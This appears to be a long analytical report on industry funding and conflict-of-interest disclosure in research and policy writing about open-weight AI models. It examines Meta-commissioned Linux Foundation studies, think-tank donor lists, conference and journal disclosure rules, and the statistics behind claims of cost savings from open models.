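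In the same newsletter, the Linux Foundation (2025) wrote that Axios and TechRepublic had featured the study. The TechRepublic article, *Open Source AI* (Jackson, 2025), was ordinary journalism, and it reported that Meta had funded the research and that critics disputed Meta's use of the term "open source". If the Foundation was referring to Meta's paid post on Axios, it was counting an advertisement as press coverage.

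The critics included Amanda Brock, chief executive of OpenUK, which promotes open technology. In ITPro's *Meta faces new ‘open washing’ accusations with AI whitepaper*, she said that Llama is not open source because its licence restricts some commercial use. "Open washing" means claiming the label without meeting its conditions. Brock also pointed out that European rules exempt open-source AI from some obligations. OpenUK has its own interest in a strict definition, but the Foundation's researchers also defined open models as those with permissive licences. If Brock is right about the licence, Meta used the study to advertise a model that might not meet the study's own definition.

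Sixteen months later, the think tank Center for Data Innovation's article *Europe Should Double Down on Its Open-Source AI Bet* cited the study to show how many developers and companies use open models. The article described them as "surveyed by the Linux Foundation" and did not mention Meta beside the figures. The Foundation's study was a review that took those figures from surveys by GitHub and McKinsey. Readers would have had to follow the link and look at the cover to learn that Meta had paid for the review, and then check its references to learn who had run the surveys.

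### Two more reports

Meta and the Foundation have since released two more reports together. *The Value of Open Source AI for APEC Economies* (Hermansen and Sandberg, 2025) covers economies in APEC, the Asia-Pacific trade group. It leaves out China, Hong Kong and Russia because, according to a footnote, Meta's open-source technologies are not available there. That business reason is a poor one for a study of open models in Asia, since China is home to Qwen, DeepSeek and Moonshot. The footnote is also the clearest evidence in any of these documents that Meta's interests shaped the research.

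Hermansen and Sandberg acknowledged that few people had studied the benefits of open-source AI in APEC countries. They extrapolated from open-source software in general and from conversations with more than 100 experts. Their largest figure, $3.8 trillion by 2038, is an estimate for all AI in the United States, but Tech Edition's *APEC economies turn to open source AI for sustainable growth* (2025) said open-source AI could produce this gain across APEC.

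Meta and the Foundation launched that report at a summit of APEC business leaders in South Korea. They released the next one, on India (Linux Foundation, 2026), at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. With three reports in nine months, Meta is a repeat customer, so the Foundation has a reason to keep it satisfied even if Meta never asks for a particular result. The timing also suggests that Meta wanted the reports to influence policy.

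### How a general donation escapes disclosure

Meta's commission is easy to trace because the money paid for a particular report. A general donation is harder to trace because it goes into a think tank's budget with no project attached. Suppose Nvidia gives a think tank $200,000 for its general work, the think tank spends it on salaries, and one of its analysts writes a paper against restrictions on open weights. The think tank can truthfully say that no company funded the paper, although Nvidia helped pay the analyst. The same would be true if Anthropic gave the money and the analyst argued for restrictions.

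The boundary between general support and project funding can be vague. In November 2020 the Hewlett Foundation gave $100,000 over two years to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. Hewlett Foundation's *Information Technology and Innovation Foundation* classes the grant as general support, but adds that the money would also support a plan to hire a fellow for cybersecurity and technology policy. Both sides knew roughly what work the grant would make possible, yet a paper by that fellow would have had no project funder to name.

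ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists about sixty donors that gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year, including Meta, Nvidia, Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic. One donor is listed only as "Anonymous". The list is alphabetical and doesn't give amounts or purposes, so readers can't tell a gift of $11,000 from one of $1 million.

### What think tanks promise

Promises are most useful when they are specific enough to check. The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank in Brussels, states in *Independence of research* that no research contract can fix findings or recommendations in advance, and that it makes all significant research funding public. An outsider who obtained a contract could tell whether CEPS had kept the first promise. A contract that specified the headlines a customer wanted would come close to breaking it.

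Other promises depend on people's intentions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Intellectual Independence Policy* commits the institute to accepting money only from donors who do not seek to influence its research, but outsiders cannot verify a donor's intentions. Under Brookings' *Research independence and integrity policies*, conclusions belong to their authors and Brookings itself takes no positions. This protects scholars from having to follow a house view, but does not disclose who funds a given scholar.

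"Editorial independence" generally means that funders do not write or approve the text. Funders can still choose which think tanks to support, and a think tank can still hire analysts whose views its donors like. The "industrial selection" that Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe works this way, without violating editorial independence.

The Manhattan Institute, a think tank in New York, says in *Research Integrity* that it does no contract research, seeks no government grants and has strict conflict-of-interest guidelines for its fellows. This policy rules out the kind of deal that Meta made with the Linux Foundation. But the institute keeps its donors' names private, whereas the Linux Foundation's reports at least name the customer.

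The institute offers its annual tax return, Form 990, but public copies normally omit donors' names. Searching donors' filings is often more productive, because American private foundations must list the grants they make. InfluenceWatch, a site run by a conservative research group, used such filings to identify several of the institute's donors, including the Thomas W. Smith Foundation, which gave $1.27 million in 2019. Some foundations also publish their grants online. The Hewlett Foundation's *Manhattan Institute for Policy Research* lists a $205,000 grant in 2020 for a project on city and state democracy. This method misses gifts that companies make directly, because companies don't have to report them this way.

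General charity ratings are little help in tracing who paid for a report. ITIF advertises a transparency seal from Candid, which collects information about charities, and a three-star rating from Charity Navigator. It earned both while listing an anonymous donor and not disclosing how much its donors gave.

The Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money*, a brief on think-tank funding, proposes a stricter standard. Any non-profit that tries to influence American policy would have to name every corporate or government donor above $10,000. The rule would cover gifts from Meta or Anthropic, but not those from private foundations or wealthy individuals. A think tank funded entirely by a foundation worried about AI, or by a founder whose fortune came from AI shares, would have nothing more to disclose.

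### Six policy pieces

The table applies these checks to six recent arguments about open weights. Five favour openness, and the sixth is the July 2026 statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

| Piece | View of open weights | Funding named with the piece | Public list of donors or members | Interested companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux Foundation, global study, May 2025 | Favourable | Commission, on the cover | Yes | Meta as customer; Meta, Google, Microsoft and IBM as members |
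| Hermansen and Sandberg, October 2025 | Favourable | Commission, on the cover | Yes | The same |
| Linux Foundation, India report, February 2026 | Favourable | Press release names Meta as joint publisher | Yes | The same |
| Anthropic's chief executive, July 2026 | Critical | The author's employer is the interested company | Not needed | Anthropic |
| Center for Data Innovation, September 2026 | Favourable | None beside the title or author | Yes, through ITIF, without amounts | Meta, Nvidia, Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic |
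| Manhattan Institute, October 2026 | Favourable, if models pass independent tests | None beside the authors or in the summary | No | Unknown |

The Center for Data Innovation is affiliated with ITIF, whose *News Room* issues the Center's statements, so ITIF's donors are the ones to check. The Center's article names Meta, Google, Nvidia and AMD as American companies that have released popular open models. Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent Alphabet are on ITIF's donor list. So is Anthropic, which would gain little from the article's advice that Europe should "double down" on open models. The list can't show why the Center took this position, but it is a reason to check whether the article treats the donors' rivals fairly.

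Even a full donor list might not show whose interests Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* serves, because its proposal could appeal both to companies that host open-weight models and to companies that sell closed ones. The paper proposes letting AI companies cooperate on security without breaking antitrust law if they commit to releasing capable open-weight models on a schedule, after independent risk tests. Hosting companies such as Together AI and Fireworks would gain models to sell access to. Sellers of closed models would get legal protection that they are already asking Congress for, but would have to give away some of what they now sell.

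Amodei's statement has the strongest tie in the table and is the easiest to judge, because his employer is well known. Critics of open-weight models who work outside the companies need the same funding search as supporters. The names to look for are companies that sell closed models, and foundations or individuals who hold shares in those companies or campaign on AI risk.

When public sources don't show who paid for a report, a reader can write to the publisher and ask whether any company that makes, hosts or competes with open models gave it money in the past two years, how much, and whether anyone at the company saw a draft. If the publisher refuses to answer, the reader has no grounds for treating the paper as independent, though the refusal doesn't prove bias.

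## What authors of scientific papers disclose

Many journals and conferences require authors to declare who funded them, so a scientific paper's funding should be easier to trace than a think-tank report's. Authors make these declarations in a competing-interest statement, usually near the end of the paper. How much the statement reveals depends on what the publisher's rule covers and whether the authors followed it. In technology research, authors often haven't followed these rules.

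### What the rules cover

Much AI research appears at conferences rather than in journals. The *Main Track Handbook* (2026) of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires authors whose papers are accepted to make two declarations, both covering the 36 months before submission. The first lists outside support for the work itself, such as grants, staff, programming help, hardware and cloud computing. The second lists financial relationships with any organisation broadly relevant to the paper, whatever the amount and even if the money paid for something else. The handbook's examples include part-time jobs, lecture fees, travel and donated computing. If Nvidia gave a university team the chips for a study of open-weight models, the team would have to disclose the gift.

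This rule doesn't clearly cover shares. Owning part of a company is arguably a financial relationship, but the examples don't include it, and NeurIPS asks authors for "sources of revenue". A founder's stake in a start-up may bring in no revenue for years and still be worth millions. Authors also don't have to repeat their main employer in the declaration, so an OpenAI employee could follow the examples closely and never mention owning OpenAI shares. The examples also leave out free or early access to a model, which a safety researcher might value more than a grant.

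NeurIPS reviewers don't see the statement because they judge anonymous submissions without acknowledgements. NeurIPS's *Funding Transparency Statement* instructs authors to add the disclosures after acceptance. Many authors post an earlier version on arXiv, a website for papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. That version can circulate for months without a statement, so readers may need the final version to find it. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, collects the information sooner. Its *Peer-review Ethics* requires authors to disclose financial conflicts, such as industry funding, during the submission process.

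Conferences also collect information about authors' jobs so that they don't assign a paper to a reviewer from the same organisation. NeurIPS authors must keep a career history, including consulting and sabbaticals, on the website OpenReview, where anyone can read it. A reader may therefore find a company job there that the paper doesn't mention.

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs leading conferences on language technology. In early 2025 it did not require authors to provide a conflict-of-interest statement, according to *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025). Bosten and Kleinberg noted that the same researchers must declare conflicts when they publish in journals, and proposed a simple statement or checkbox at submission.

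Journals differ in how many years of past funding authors must disclose. A 2026 study of social media research by Bak-Coleman and colleagues gives the period as three years for *Nature*, four for *PNAS* and five for *Science*. Suppose Meta funded a researcher until the end of 2022 and she submitted a paper on open-weight models in June 2026. She would have to declare the funding in *Science* or *PNAS*, but not in *Nature* or at NeurIPS.

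Journals and conferences also differ in what they ask researchers to disclose. In an online discussion of disclosure rules, the philosopher Patrick Lin noted that *Science* asks about political, religious or other beliefs that might interfere with unbiased publication. He added that neither *Science* nor *Nature* mentions travel support in its policy, whereas NeurIPS gives it as an example. Bak-Coleman and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most scientists know they should report direct payments and shares, but that disclosure varies for past funding, special access to data and joint work with company researchers.

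Enforcement is weak. NeurIPS has no specific penalty for a missing or false funding statement, though it can revoke a paper's publication and inform the authors' universities for breaches of its code of ethics. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say that journals have few formal ways to check whether a disclosure is accurate. They want failures to disclose treated like other ethical breaches, and suggest penalties such as mandatory retraction for authors and removal from the reviewer pool for reviewers. They also suggest that journals share a database of conflicts of interest, partly to protect authors from honest mistakes.

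### How often authors comply

Researchers who measure undisclosed ties have to find them without the authors' help. Bak-Coleman and colleagues searched public records, such as the funding statements in authors' other papers and the companies' lists of grant winners, and reported in 2026 that 49% of 295 social media papers had recent ties to at least one of four large technology companies. They counted a paper as tied if, within the journal's look-back period, at least one author had worked for one of the companies, received money from it or written a paper with its employees.

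Only 20% of the papers contained any disclosure of a link to a company, for instance in the funding section, and 13% had one in a competing-interest statement. The researchers found no clear sign that disclosure had improved over time.

In 227 of the papers, the authors declared that they had no competing interests, but 42% of those papers had a company tie. Across the whole collection, 49% of papers had one, so the declaration was only weak evidence that a paper had no tie.

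These figures are based on a broad definition of a tie. Joint papers were the most common kind, and a link to any of the four companies counted even if the paper was about another company's platform. Counting only financial ties in the same records would give a lower total.

But the records also miss a lot of money. The researchers compared them with the CVs of academics who had edited the papers and found that public data showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. The search also couldn't detect most shareholdings, consulting work or gifts without conditions.

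Some editors and reviewers also had company ties. Of the papers handled by an academic editor, 35% had an editor with a recent company tie, and none of the published papers mentioned the tie. Among 82 reviewers who had agreed to be named, about 30% had ties recent enough to report. They may have told the journal privately, but a reader of the paper would not know.

Failing to declare a tie to a company doesn't prove that an author is dishonest. In their 2025 article, Bak-Coleman and colleagues described papers whose authors named a company as a funder in the acknowledgements but declared no competing interests. These authors were probably not trying to hide the money, since they reported it in the same paper. It is more likely, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues also argue, that many researchers don't consider company funding a conflict of interest.

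The same article contains weaker evidence, a comparison of people with papers. Meta's research blog named more than 1,000 people who had received grants or fellowships, while a search of a large publication database found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged Meta's funding. Some grants produce no paper, others produce several, and a fellowship holder may publish on something unrelated, so the gap does not measure the rate of non-disclosure.

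Bosten and Kleinberg counted the company affiliations listed on the first pages of language-technology papers. They downloaded nearly 67,000 papers published from 2000 to 2024, kept 58,687 after removing faulty records, and searched the affiliations for company names and abbreviations such as "Ltd". At least one author had a company affiliation in 16,226 papers, or 27.65%. The share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still above a third in 2024. By venue, it was 35% at EMNLP, a leading conference, and 18% at workshops.

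Bosten and Kleinberg treat any company affiliation as a conflict of interest. Their definition, like the medical one, does not require that the person act on the interest. Counting every affiliation is too broad for judging a particular study. It includes a paper by an Uber engineer on how to parse sentences, although it's hard to see which result Uber would prefer.

It is also too narrow, because a professor who lists only a university doesn't count even if a company paid for the research. A listed affiliation is itself a disclosure, so the 27.65% is not a rate of hidden ties. The two studies suggest that company links are common in both fields and that affiliations reveal only some of them. Neither study looks specifically at research on open-weight models, although Meta, Google and Microsoft are important in both social media and AI.

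### "A Path" and its critics

*A Path for Science‑ and Evidence‑based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) appeared on its own website in September 2024. Casper and colleagues criticised its call for a high standard of evidence. Its seventeen authors included some of the best-known computer scientists in the United States, and most of the seventeen work at universities.

These are the five authors whose undisclosed company ties Casper and colleagues identified:

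| Author | Company tie |
|---|---|
| Joelle Pineau | Vice-president of AI research at Meta |
| Percy Liang | Co-founder of Together AI |
| Ion Stoica | Co-founder of Databricks and Anyscale |
| Fei-Fei Li | Co-founder of World Labs |
| Gaël Varoquaux | Co-founder of :probabl |

The article was about AI policy in general, but a high standard of evidence makes early limits on releasing open weights less likely, and such limits would have hurt both Meta and Together AI.

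The original version did not mention outside jobs. In October 2024 the authors added a note that "several authors have unlisted affiliations in addition to their listed university affiliation", and that the article gave only their personal views. Casper and colleagues rightly regard this as inadequate. The note did not identify the authors or companies involved, so readers could not tell whether the affiliations created a conflict of interest.

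Casper and colleagues go further than the evidence when they write of "conveniently hidden industry ties", which implies that the authors meant to conceal them. Anyone could have found the senior posts at Meta and Databricks with a quick search. Stanford Law School's catalogue lists the article as a blog posting, so it did not go through the disclosure procedure of a journal or conference. Carelessness explains the omission at least as well as concealment does, though the effect on a busy official would be much the same.

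The recommendations don't simply follow the companies' interests either. *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* (2024) also called for more transparency about how AI is designed and developed, and for tools to monitor harm after release, both of which companies often resist. Casper and colleagues acknowledge the call for transparency but complain that it gives regulators no definite role.

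The authors do not appear to have answered the disclosure charge in print. The lead author, Rishi Bommasani, has since cited the critics on a related point. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), he accepted that the AI industry has a clear interest in AI policy and that NeurIPS depends heavily on its money. He thinks the conference can manage this as it already handles reviewers' conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues thank Bommasani and Dawn Song, another of the seventeen authors, for discussions, so the two sides had been in contact.

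The authors later improved their disclosure. In July 2025 all seventeen, with three new co-authors, published an expanded version in a scientific journal, and its acknowledgements link individual authors to companies. They list ties for Li, Stoica and Liang, and some that the critics had not listed, including Sanjeev Arora's part-time job at Meta and Yejin Choi's consulting for Nvidia, though these may have begun after the first version. They do not mention Pineau's work as a vice-president at Meta or Varoquaux's company, though the authors may have told the journal more than it printed.

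The critics' article also fails the test. Casper and colleagues published it as a blog post for ICLR, another machine-learning conference, and it is as openly political as the article they criticise. They list their affiliations, MIT and the Canadian institute Mila, and thank nine people, but do not say who funded their work or whether they have competing interests. Readers can't tell whether the authors had nothing to declare or left something out, and would want to know about any money from AI companies or from groups that campaign for AI regulation.

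The seventeen authors' omission is the more serious of the two. Casper and colleagues documented company posts that the seventeen had left out, while nobody has shown that the critics left anything out. Still, the critics call for ethical disclosure, so they might have been expected to include the one sentence that would have settled the question.

Disclosure matters less when the author's employer is obvious. In December 2024 Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, also argued that new AI rules should wait until the marginal risks are better understood. He published the argument on the firm's website, where few readers would have assumed he was disinterested.

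### The philosophers' letter

In mid-2026 two philosophers of science, Cailin O'Connor and Craig Callender, wrote an open letter asking philosophy journals to adopt stricter rules and make authors disclose relevant industry ties. The philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026) reprinted part of the letter. About 170 people had signed it when O'Connor and Callender (2026) explained their reasons in *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*. The *Journal of Philosophy* said it would consider the letter before reopening for submissions.

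Philosophers calling for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures write that the field once had little need for such rules because companies seldom paid philosophers, but that technology companies now fund labs, fellowships and consulting in AI ethics. In UC Irvine's *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures* (2026), O'Connor says that links between industry and philosophy have grown greatly in the past five years. O'Connor also co-wrote both articles by Bak-Coleman and colleagues, so some of the best evidence for stricter disclosure comes partly from someone campaigning for it.

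Kumar (2026), in *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, accepts the letter's main demand that authors disclose industry funding, because readers can't see which questions a philosopher chose to leave out or which objections got too little space. But he thinks the letter goes too far by asking authors to disclose close personal relationships with company employees, asking them to add disclosures to papers they have already published, and supporting retraction in some cases where they fail to disclose. He would correct those papers instead.

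Kumar also argues that the letter concentrates on the wrong source of bias. In his view, most philosophy about AI is hostile to it because journals and funders reward people who find problems with it. He thinks a few company-funded enthusiasts therefore make the field more balanced. He singles out the Mellon Foundation, which has prioritised social justice in all its grants since 2020. He does not count the papers for and against AI. He discloses that a research consortium and the John Templeton Foundation supported his essay.

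Callender replied that a small amount of sponsored work can do a lot of harm. He said that most of the money for research linking tobacco to lung cancer came from public and non-profit sources, and that a handful of scientists still had a large effect on public doubt about climate change. He answers the claim that a minority can't matter, but he doesn't show that company-funded philosophers have had such an effect. The dispute matters little to the case for disclosure, since Kumar's argument about Mellon is a reason to name foundations as well as companies.

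Academics whom the rule would affect raised practical objections. Lin signed the letter but worried about the paperwork, and said he could not work out who had sponsored every conference trip he took in twenty years. O'Connor replied that inconvenience should not stop journals from revealing industry influence, and Callender recalled that drug companies used to fly doctors to the Bahamas and Paris. Another commenter, J.P. Loo, suggested a public register in which each academic would keep one up-to-date list of interests. Readers could then see how a person's ties had changed, and authors wouldn't have to amend old papers.

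Some signatories may want more than transparency. Daniel Greco, a philosopher who does contract work for an AI company, did not object to disclosure but asked whether journals would eventually refuse company-funded papers. Callender said the letter is only a call for transparency, though he personally favours cutting ties in special cases such as tobacco. He noted that the University of California has a compromise policy, which lets researchers accept tobacco money after a special review.

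### A checklist that includes shares and model access

A checklist published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026 covers more ties than the NeurIPS rule. Stefan Feuerriegel and colleagues wrote it for behavioural scientists who use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It covers prompts, data and validation, and its last required item is on competing interests. Marks and Vollberg (2026) reproduce that item's wording, with their own answers, in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*. The table compares the item with the NeurIPS rule.

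| Tie | NeurIPS, 2026 | Checklist, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Research grant | Named | Named |
| Current or past job | Named | Named |
| Free computing power | Named | Named |
| Free access to a model | Not named | Named |
| Shares | Not named | Named |
| Relative's job at an AI company | Not named | Named |
| Travel costs | Named | Not named |
| Period covered | 36 months | Current and past ties, with no fixed limit |

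Authors who use the checklist must report these ties whether or not they think the ties affected the research. This removes a judgement that many social media researchers seem to have got wrong. The item also covers ties to any company with a financial interest in language models, including investors, so a researcher studying a Meta model would have to report owning Nvidia shares.

Marks and Vollberg tested how language models rate financial gains and losses. They disclose that Marks works for the bank NatWest but did the research in his own time, and that a Swiss public grant paid about $70 for access to the models. They add that no AI company provided money, computing power, model access or other support. This is much more informative than "no competing interests" because readers can see which kinds of support the authors ruled out.

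But they don't mention shares or relatives, although the checklist covers both. They may well have had none to report. Still, the form has one box for six kinds of tie, which makes it easy to answer for some and skip the rest. Separate questions would avoid this. The checklist was also written for behavioural science, so researchers publishing an economic study or a safety test of an open-weight model have no particular reason to fill it in. Readers can still use it as a list of questions to ask them.

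### What a full statement leaves out

Disclosure does not remove bias. If Meta pays for a study that compares its open model with an unusually weak alternative, disclosing the funding gives readers a reason to check the comparison but does not make it fairer. Nor does disclosure correct industrial selection, because a company can still choose researchers whose methods or views suit it, even if they all disclose the funding.

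Readers also need to know how the company could benefit from the research. An official who has never heard of Together AI learns little from "The second author advises Together AI" unless the disclosure adds that the company earns money by running open-weight models. None of the rules described here clearly requires that explanation.

Shares are the hardest interest to detect because private companies seldom publish the names of small shareholders. If an author doesn't mention a stake, nobody else is likely to find it. A professor who lists only Stanford as an affiliation may own part of an AI start-up, and someone who lists OpenAI may own a few thousand dollars' worth of its shares or a few million. Grants are often mentioned in other papers or on a funder's website, and a founder or director is easier to identify, from the company's website or the author's own biography.

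Bak-Coleman and colleagues recommend that independent researchers state which ties they don't have, and their own statement is a good example. They report that two of them received conference accommodation paid for by Google and Meta and gave a paid talk at Amazon, and that their university centre received money and cloud credits from Microsoft. They then state that they have no other funding, collaboration or employment involving any company that runs a social media platform. Researchers studying an open-weight model might, just as usefully, state that Meta provided $40,000 of computing power and access to the model two weeks before release, that one author owns shares in Nvidia, and that no author has other ties to a company that makes, hosts or competes with open models.

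## Checking a funded study of economic benefit

The Linux Foundation's May 2025 study, which Meta commissioned, is mostly a review of other people's evidence. Readers can therefore trace a figure to the original survey or paper and compare the review's claim with what the researchers measured.

Four claims from the Foundation need this check most, and none of them measures what open models save. The Foundation reported that 89% of organisations using AI use open source AI, that business units cut their costs by more than 50%, that companies would spend 3.5 times as much on software if open source did not exist, and that two thirds of organisations believe open source AI is cheaper.

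### Who counts as a user

Meta announced that 89% of organisations that use AI use open source AI "in some form". The Foundation had asked more broadly about open source in the infrastructure on which companies run their AI, which can include operating systems, databases and programming tools such as PyTorch. A bank that rents a closed model from OpenAI and connects it to its records with an open source database would count towards the 89%, even if it had never downloaded an open model.

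The 2025 study defined open source AI more narrowly, as models with permissive licences, so the survey can't show how many companies use such models. Meta's paid post on Axios, which said that nearly nine in ten organisations used some open source technology "in their AI infrastructure", was closer to the evidence than its own announcement.

Even within infrastructure, organisations that "use" open source vary widely in how much they use. Among organisations that had adopted AI, 11% reported no open source in their AI infrastructure, 27% said it made up a quarter or less, and 37% said it made up more than half. The remaining 25% were in between. Someone who hears only the 89% figure could wrongly assume that most of these organisations rely mainly on open source.

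The people who answered the Linux Foundation's *2024 Generative AI Survey* (2024) may also have been unusually keen on open source. The Foundation invited professionals who knew how their organisations used generative AI. It offered those who qualified and finished 30% off a Linux Foundation training course or exam, and promised a donation to a fund that sends open-source developers to events. Both rewards would appeal most to people who already work with open source. The Foundation also promised to publish the data, which would let readers check who responded.

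Download counts are similarly weak evidence of economic benefit, because one developer may download several versions of a model and an automated system may fetch the same file each time it starts. Meta cited 1.2 billion downloads of Llama as a sign that open-weight models were becoming the industry standard, but that figure doesn't show how many companies do useful work with Llama.

### The 50% saving

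The claim that business units cut their costs by more than half almost certainly comes from a misreading of a chart by McKinsey, the consulting firm. Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues (2025), in *The state of AI*, surveyed 1,491 people in 101 countries in July 2024. They asked people whose organisations used generative AI in a particular function, such as human resources, how it had changed costs there over the past year. In six functions, more than half reported a decrease:

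| Function | Reported any saving | Saved 20% or more | Saved 11–19% | Saved 10% or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain and inventory | 61% | 7% | 15% | 39% |
| Service operations | 58% | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| Strategy and corporate finance | 56% | 15% | 6% | 35% |
| Human resources | 56% | 10% | 14% | 32% |
| Software engineering | 52% | 13% | 16% | 23% |
| Risk, legal and compliance | 51% | 13% | 9% | 29% |

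All these percentages are shares of respondents. In supply chain management, 61% reported some saving, but only 7% reported a saving of at least 20%, the highest category in the chart. The chart therefore cannot show whether any respondent's costs fell by half. In every function in the table except software engineering, most respondents who reported a saving put it at 10% or less.

For a rough estimate of the error, suppose savings averaged 5% in the lowest category, 15% in the middle one and 25% in the highest, and that everyone else saved nothing. The average saving would then be between 5% and 7% in each of the ten functions in McKinsey's chart. Even if the highest category averaged 40%, no function would reach 10%. The true averages could be lower, because "everyone else" includes people who reported that costs had gone up.

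The survey also covered all kinds of generative AI. Singla and colleagues did not separate open from closed models in the chart, so all the savings could have come from closed ones. More than 80% of respondents saw no tangible effect on their whole organisation's operating profit.

McKinsey has since changed the question. Earlier editions asked about individual uses of AI and combined the answers for each function. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, asked 1,719 people about each function as a whole. The highest share reporting a saving was 41%, again in supply chain management, and 37% of respondents credited AI with at least some of their organisation's operating profit. The lower figure for savings doesn't show that they have shrunk since 2024, because the new question also covered AI in general, not just generative AI. But a result that could fall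 by 20 percentage points after a change of wording is weak support for a headline claim.

McKinsey advises companies on adopting AI, so it also gains from reports of large savings. Even so, its researchers were more careful than the people who quoted them.

### The value of ordinary open-source software

The 3.5-times figure comes from *The Value of Open Source Software*, a January 2024 working paper by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou. According to The Stack, the paper found that companies would need to spend 3.5 times more on software if open source did not exist. The research is serious, but it covered ordinary programs, such as the code behind websites, and not AI models.

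Accounts of the method by The Decoder and by Tidelift, a company that works with open-source developers, make it possible to follow the calculation:

1. The researchers measured how much code the most widely used open-source packages contain. They estimated that writing all of it again, once, would cost $4.15 billion. They called this the supply-side value.
2. They estimated how widely companies use each package. One dataset, Census II, covers open-source code inside companies' products, and another, BuiltWith, covers code on their websites.
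3. They assumed that every company using a package would have to write its own replacement. The total came to $8.8 trillion, the demand-side value.
4. They compared this with worldwide software spending, which was about $3.4 trillion in 2020. Adding $8.8 trillion to $3.4 trillion gives $12.2 trillion, or roughly 3.5 times what companies spend now.

The demand-side value is about 2,100 times the supply-side value because the researchers counted the same code again for every company that uses it, as if each company would write its own version. In practice, if a database were missing, a few software firms would write one and sell it to the rest. Users would pay more than they do today, but probably far less than $8.8 trillion, because competing sellers would push the price down.

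In *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”*, Whitacre (2024), who then worked for the software company Sentry, called the paper fundamentally flawed but found parts of it helpful. His verdict is fair if readers quote only the higher value, as most people do, but too harsh if they treat the two values as the ends of a range, which is a reasonable way to describe something nobody can observe.

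The ratio is even less suitable for AI models. Few companies would train a large model themselves if they couldn't download one. Most would rent a closed model, and many could download a different open one. Suppose 1,000 companies each spend $100,000 a year running an open model that cost its developer $50 million to train. The numbers are invented, but they show how much the result depends on the alternative:

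| What the companies would do without the model | Extra cost |
|---|---|
| Each train a model of its own | $50 billion, once |
| Share the cost of training one model | $50 million, once |
| Rent a closed model for $300,000 a year each | $200 million a year |
| Run another free model that is just as good | Almost nothing |

The 3.5-times figure rests on the assumption in the top row. A typical company choosing an AI model today would much more realistically rent a closed model or run another free one. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral all give models away, so most users would lose little if any single open model disappeared. They would lose more if all open models disappeared at once, because closed-model sellers would then face less pressure to keep prices low.

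Some articles have also misdescribed what Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou's $8.8 trillion measures. SiliconANGLE's *Research shows open source fuels economic growth, AI innovation* (2025) gave $9 trillion, almost certainly the same estimate rounded up, and called it new research from the Linux Foundation. According to the article, the figure combined the development time that companies saved with the profits they made from using open source, but the four steps above don't include profits. All Things Open, in an account of a speech by Nagle, described the $8.8 trillion as open source's value "to AI".

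### Opinions and prices

The Foundation's fourth claim is about what people think. Meta worded it accurately, announcing that two thirds of organisations surveyed "believe" open source AI is cheaper to deploy and that nearly half of those organisations gave cost savings as a reason for choosing it. But the same announcement includes a quotation about "measurable cost savings", which a survey of beliefs can't support.

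Few companies run the same work on an open and a closed model and compare the bills. A manager who chose an open model to save money will probably say that it did, and may not count the three months engineers spent setting it up. A company that tried an open model and gave up is less likely to answer a survey about open source.

An additional problem with surveys that link open tools to profits is that the tools may not have caused the profits. ITPro described a January 2025 survey by the polling firm Morning Consult and IBM, which releases open models and sells consulting, as evidence that companies using open source AI tools are more likely to see a positive return on their investment. Even if the answers were accurate, companies with strong engineering teams may be more likely both to choose open tools and to make money from AI, whichever tools they use.

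The strongest evidence here that open models can save companies money comes from prices. Nagle and Daniel Yue, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, compared open and closed models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. According to MIT Sloan, MIT's business school, they found that open models reached about 90% of the performance of closed ones on release and soon narrowed the gap, while costing 87% less to run. Anyone can look up the prices and repeat the comparison.

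A lower price per token doesn't always mean a cheaper result. A token is a fragment of text, often a word or part of one. Suppose a task takes 10,000 tokens, and a closed model costs $10 per million tokens while an open one costs $1.30. The task costs 10 cents with the closed model and 1.3 cents with the open one, a saving of 8.7 cents. That pays for about five seconds of an employee's time at $60 an hour. If the open model's answer takes the employee six seconds longer to check, the company loses money. But if the company runs the task on ten million documents a year and nobody reads the output, it saves $870,000.

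A seller of closed models could bias the comparison in the other direction by comparing its own price per token with the costs of a company that buys expensive chips and leaves them idle most of the day. The idle chips raise the cost of each answer, but the company could instead have rented an open model by the token and paid only for what it used.

### The dispute over Llama

Amanda Brock of OpenUK says Llama's licence is too restrictive for it to count as open source, and ITPro reported her complaint that neither Meta nor the study acknowledges this. Jackson wrote that Meta had released its models as open source "by its own criteria" since Llama 2 in 2023.

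McKinsey's *Open source technology in the age of AI*, like Meta, uses the term "open source" loosely. It lists Llama as open source, along with Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and the OLMo models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. Brock has the better argument, because programmers have long understood open-source software to mean software that anyone may use for any purpose. A licence that excludes some businesses does not meet that condition.

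This makes little difference to claims about a small company's costs, since the company can run Llama without paying Meta either way. It matters more for counts of adopters, because leaving out Llama could lower the total considerably. It also weakens any argument that relies on findings about ordinary open-source software. Much of that software's value comes from the freedom to modify it, build it into a product and sell the result, but a company whose use falls outside Llama's licence doesn't have that freedom.

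A study can avoid the dispute by calling the models "open-weight" and describing their licences. If it uses "open source" instead, readers need to check whether its numbers include Llama.

### Trillions for whole regions

The largest number in the series Meta has commissioned is the APEC report's $3.8 trillion productivity gain, an estimate for all AI in the United States. On an opening page, Hermansen and Sandberg attribute it to "AI adoption" in "some APEC economies". They also write "up to", so the number is the top of a range.

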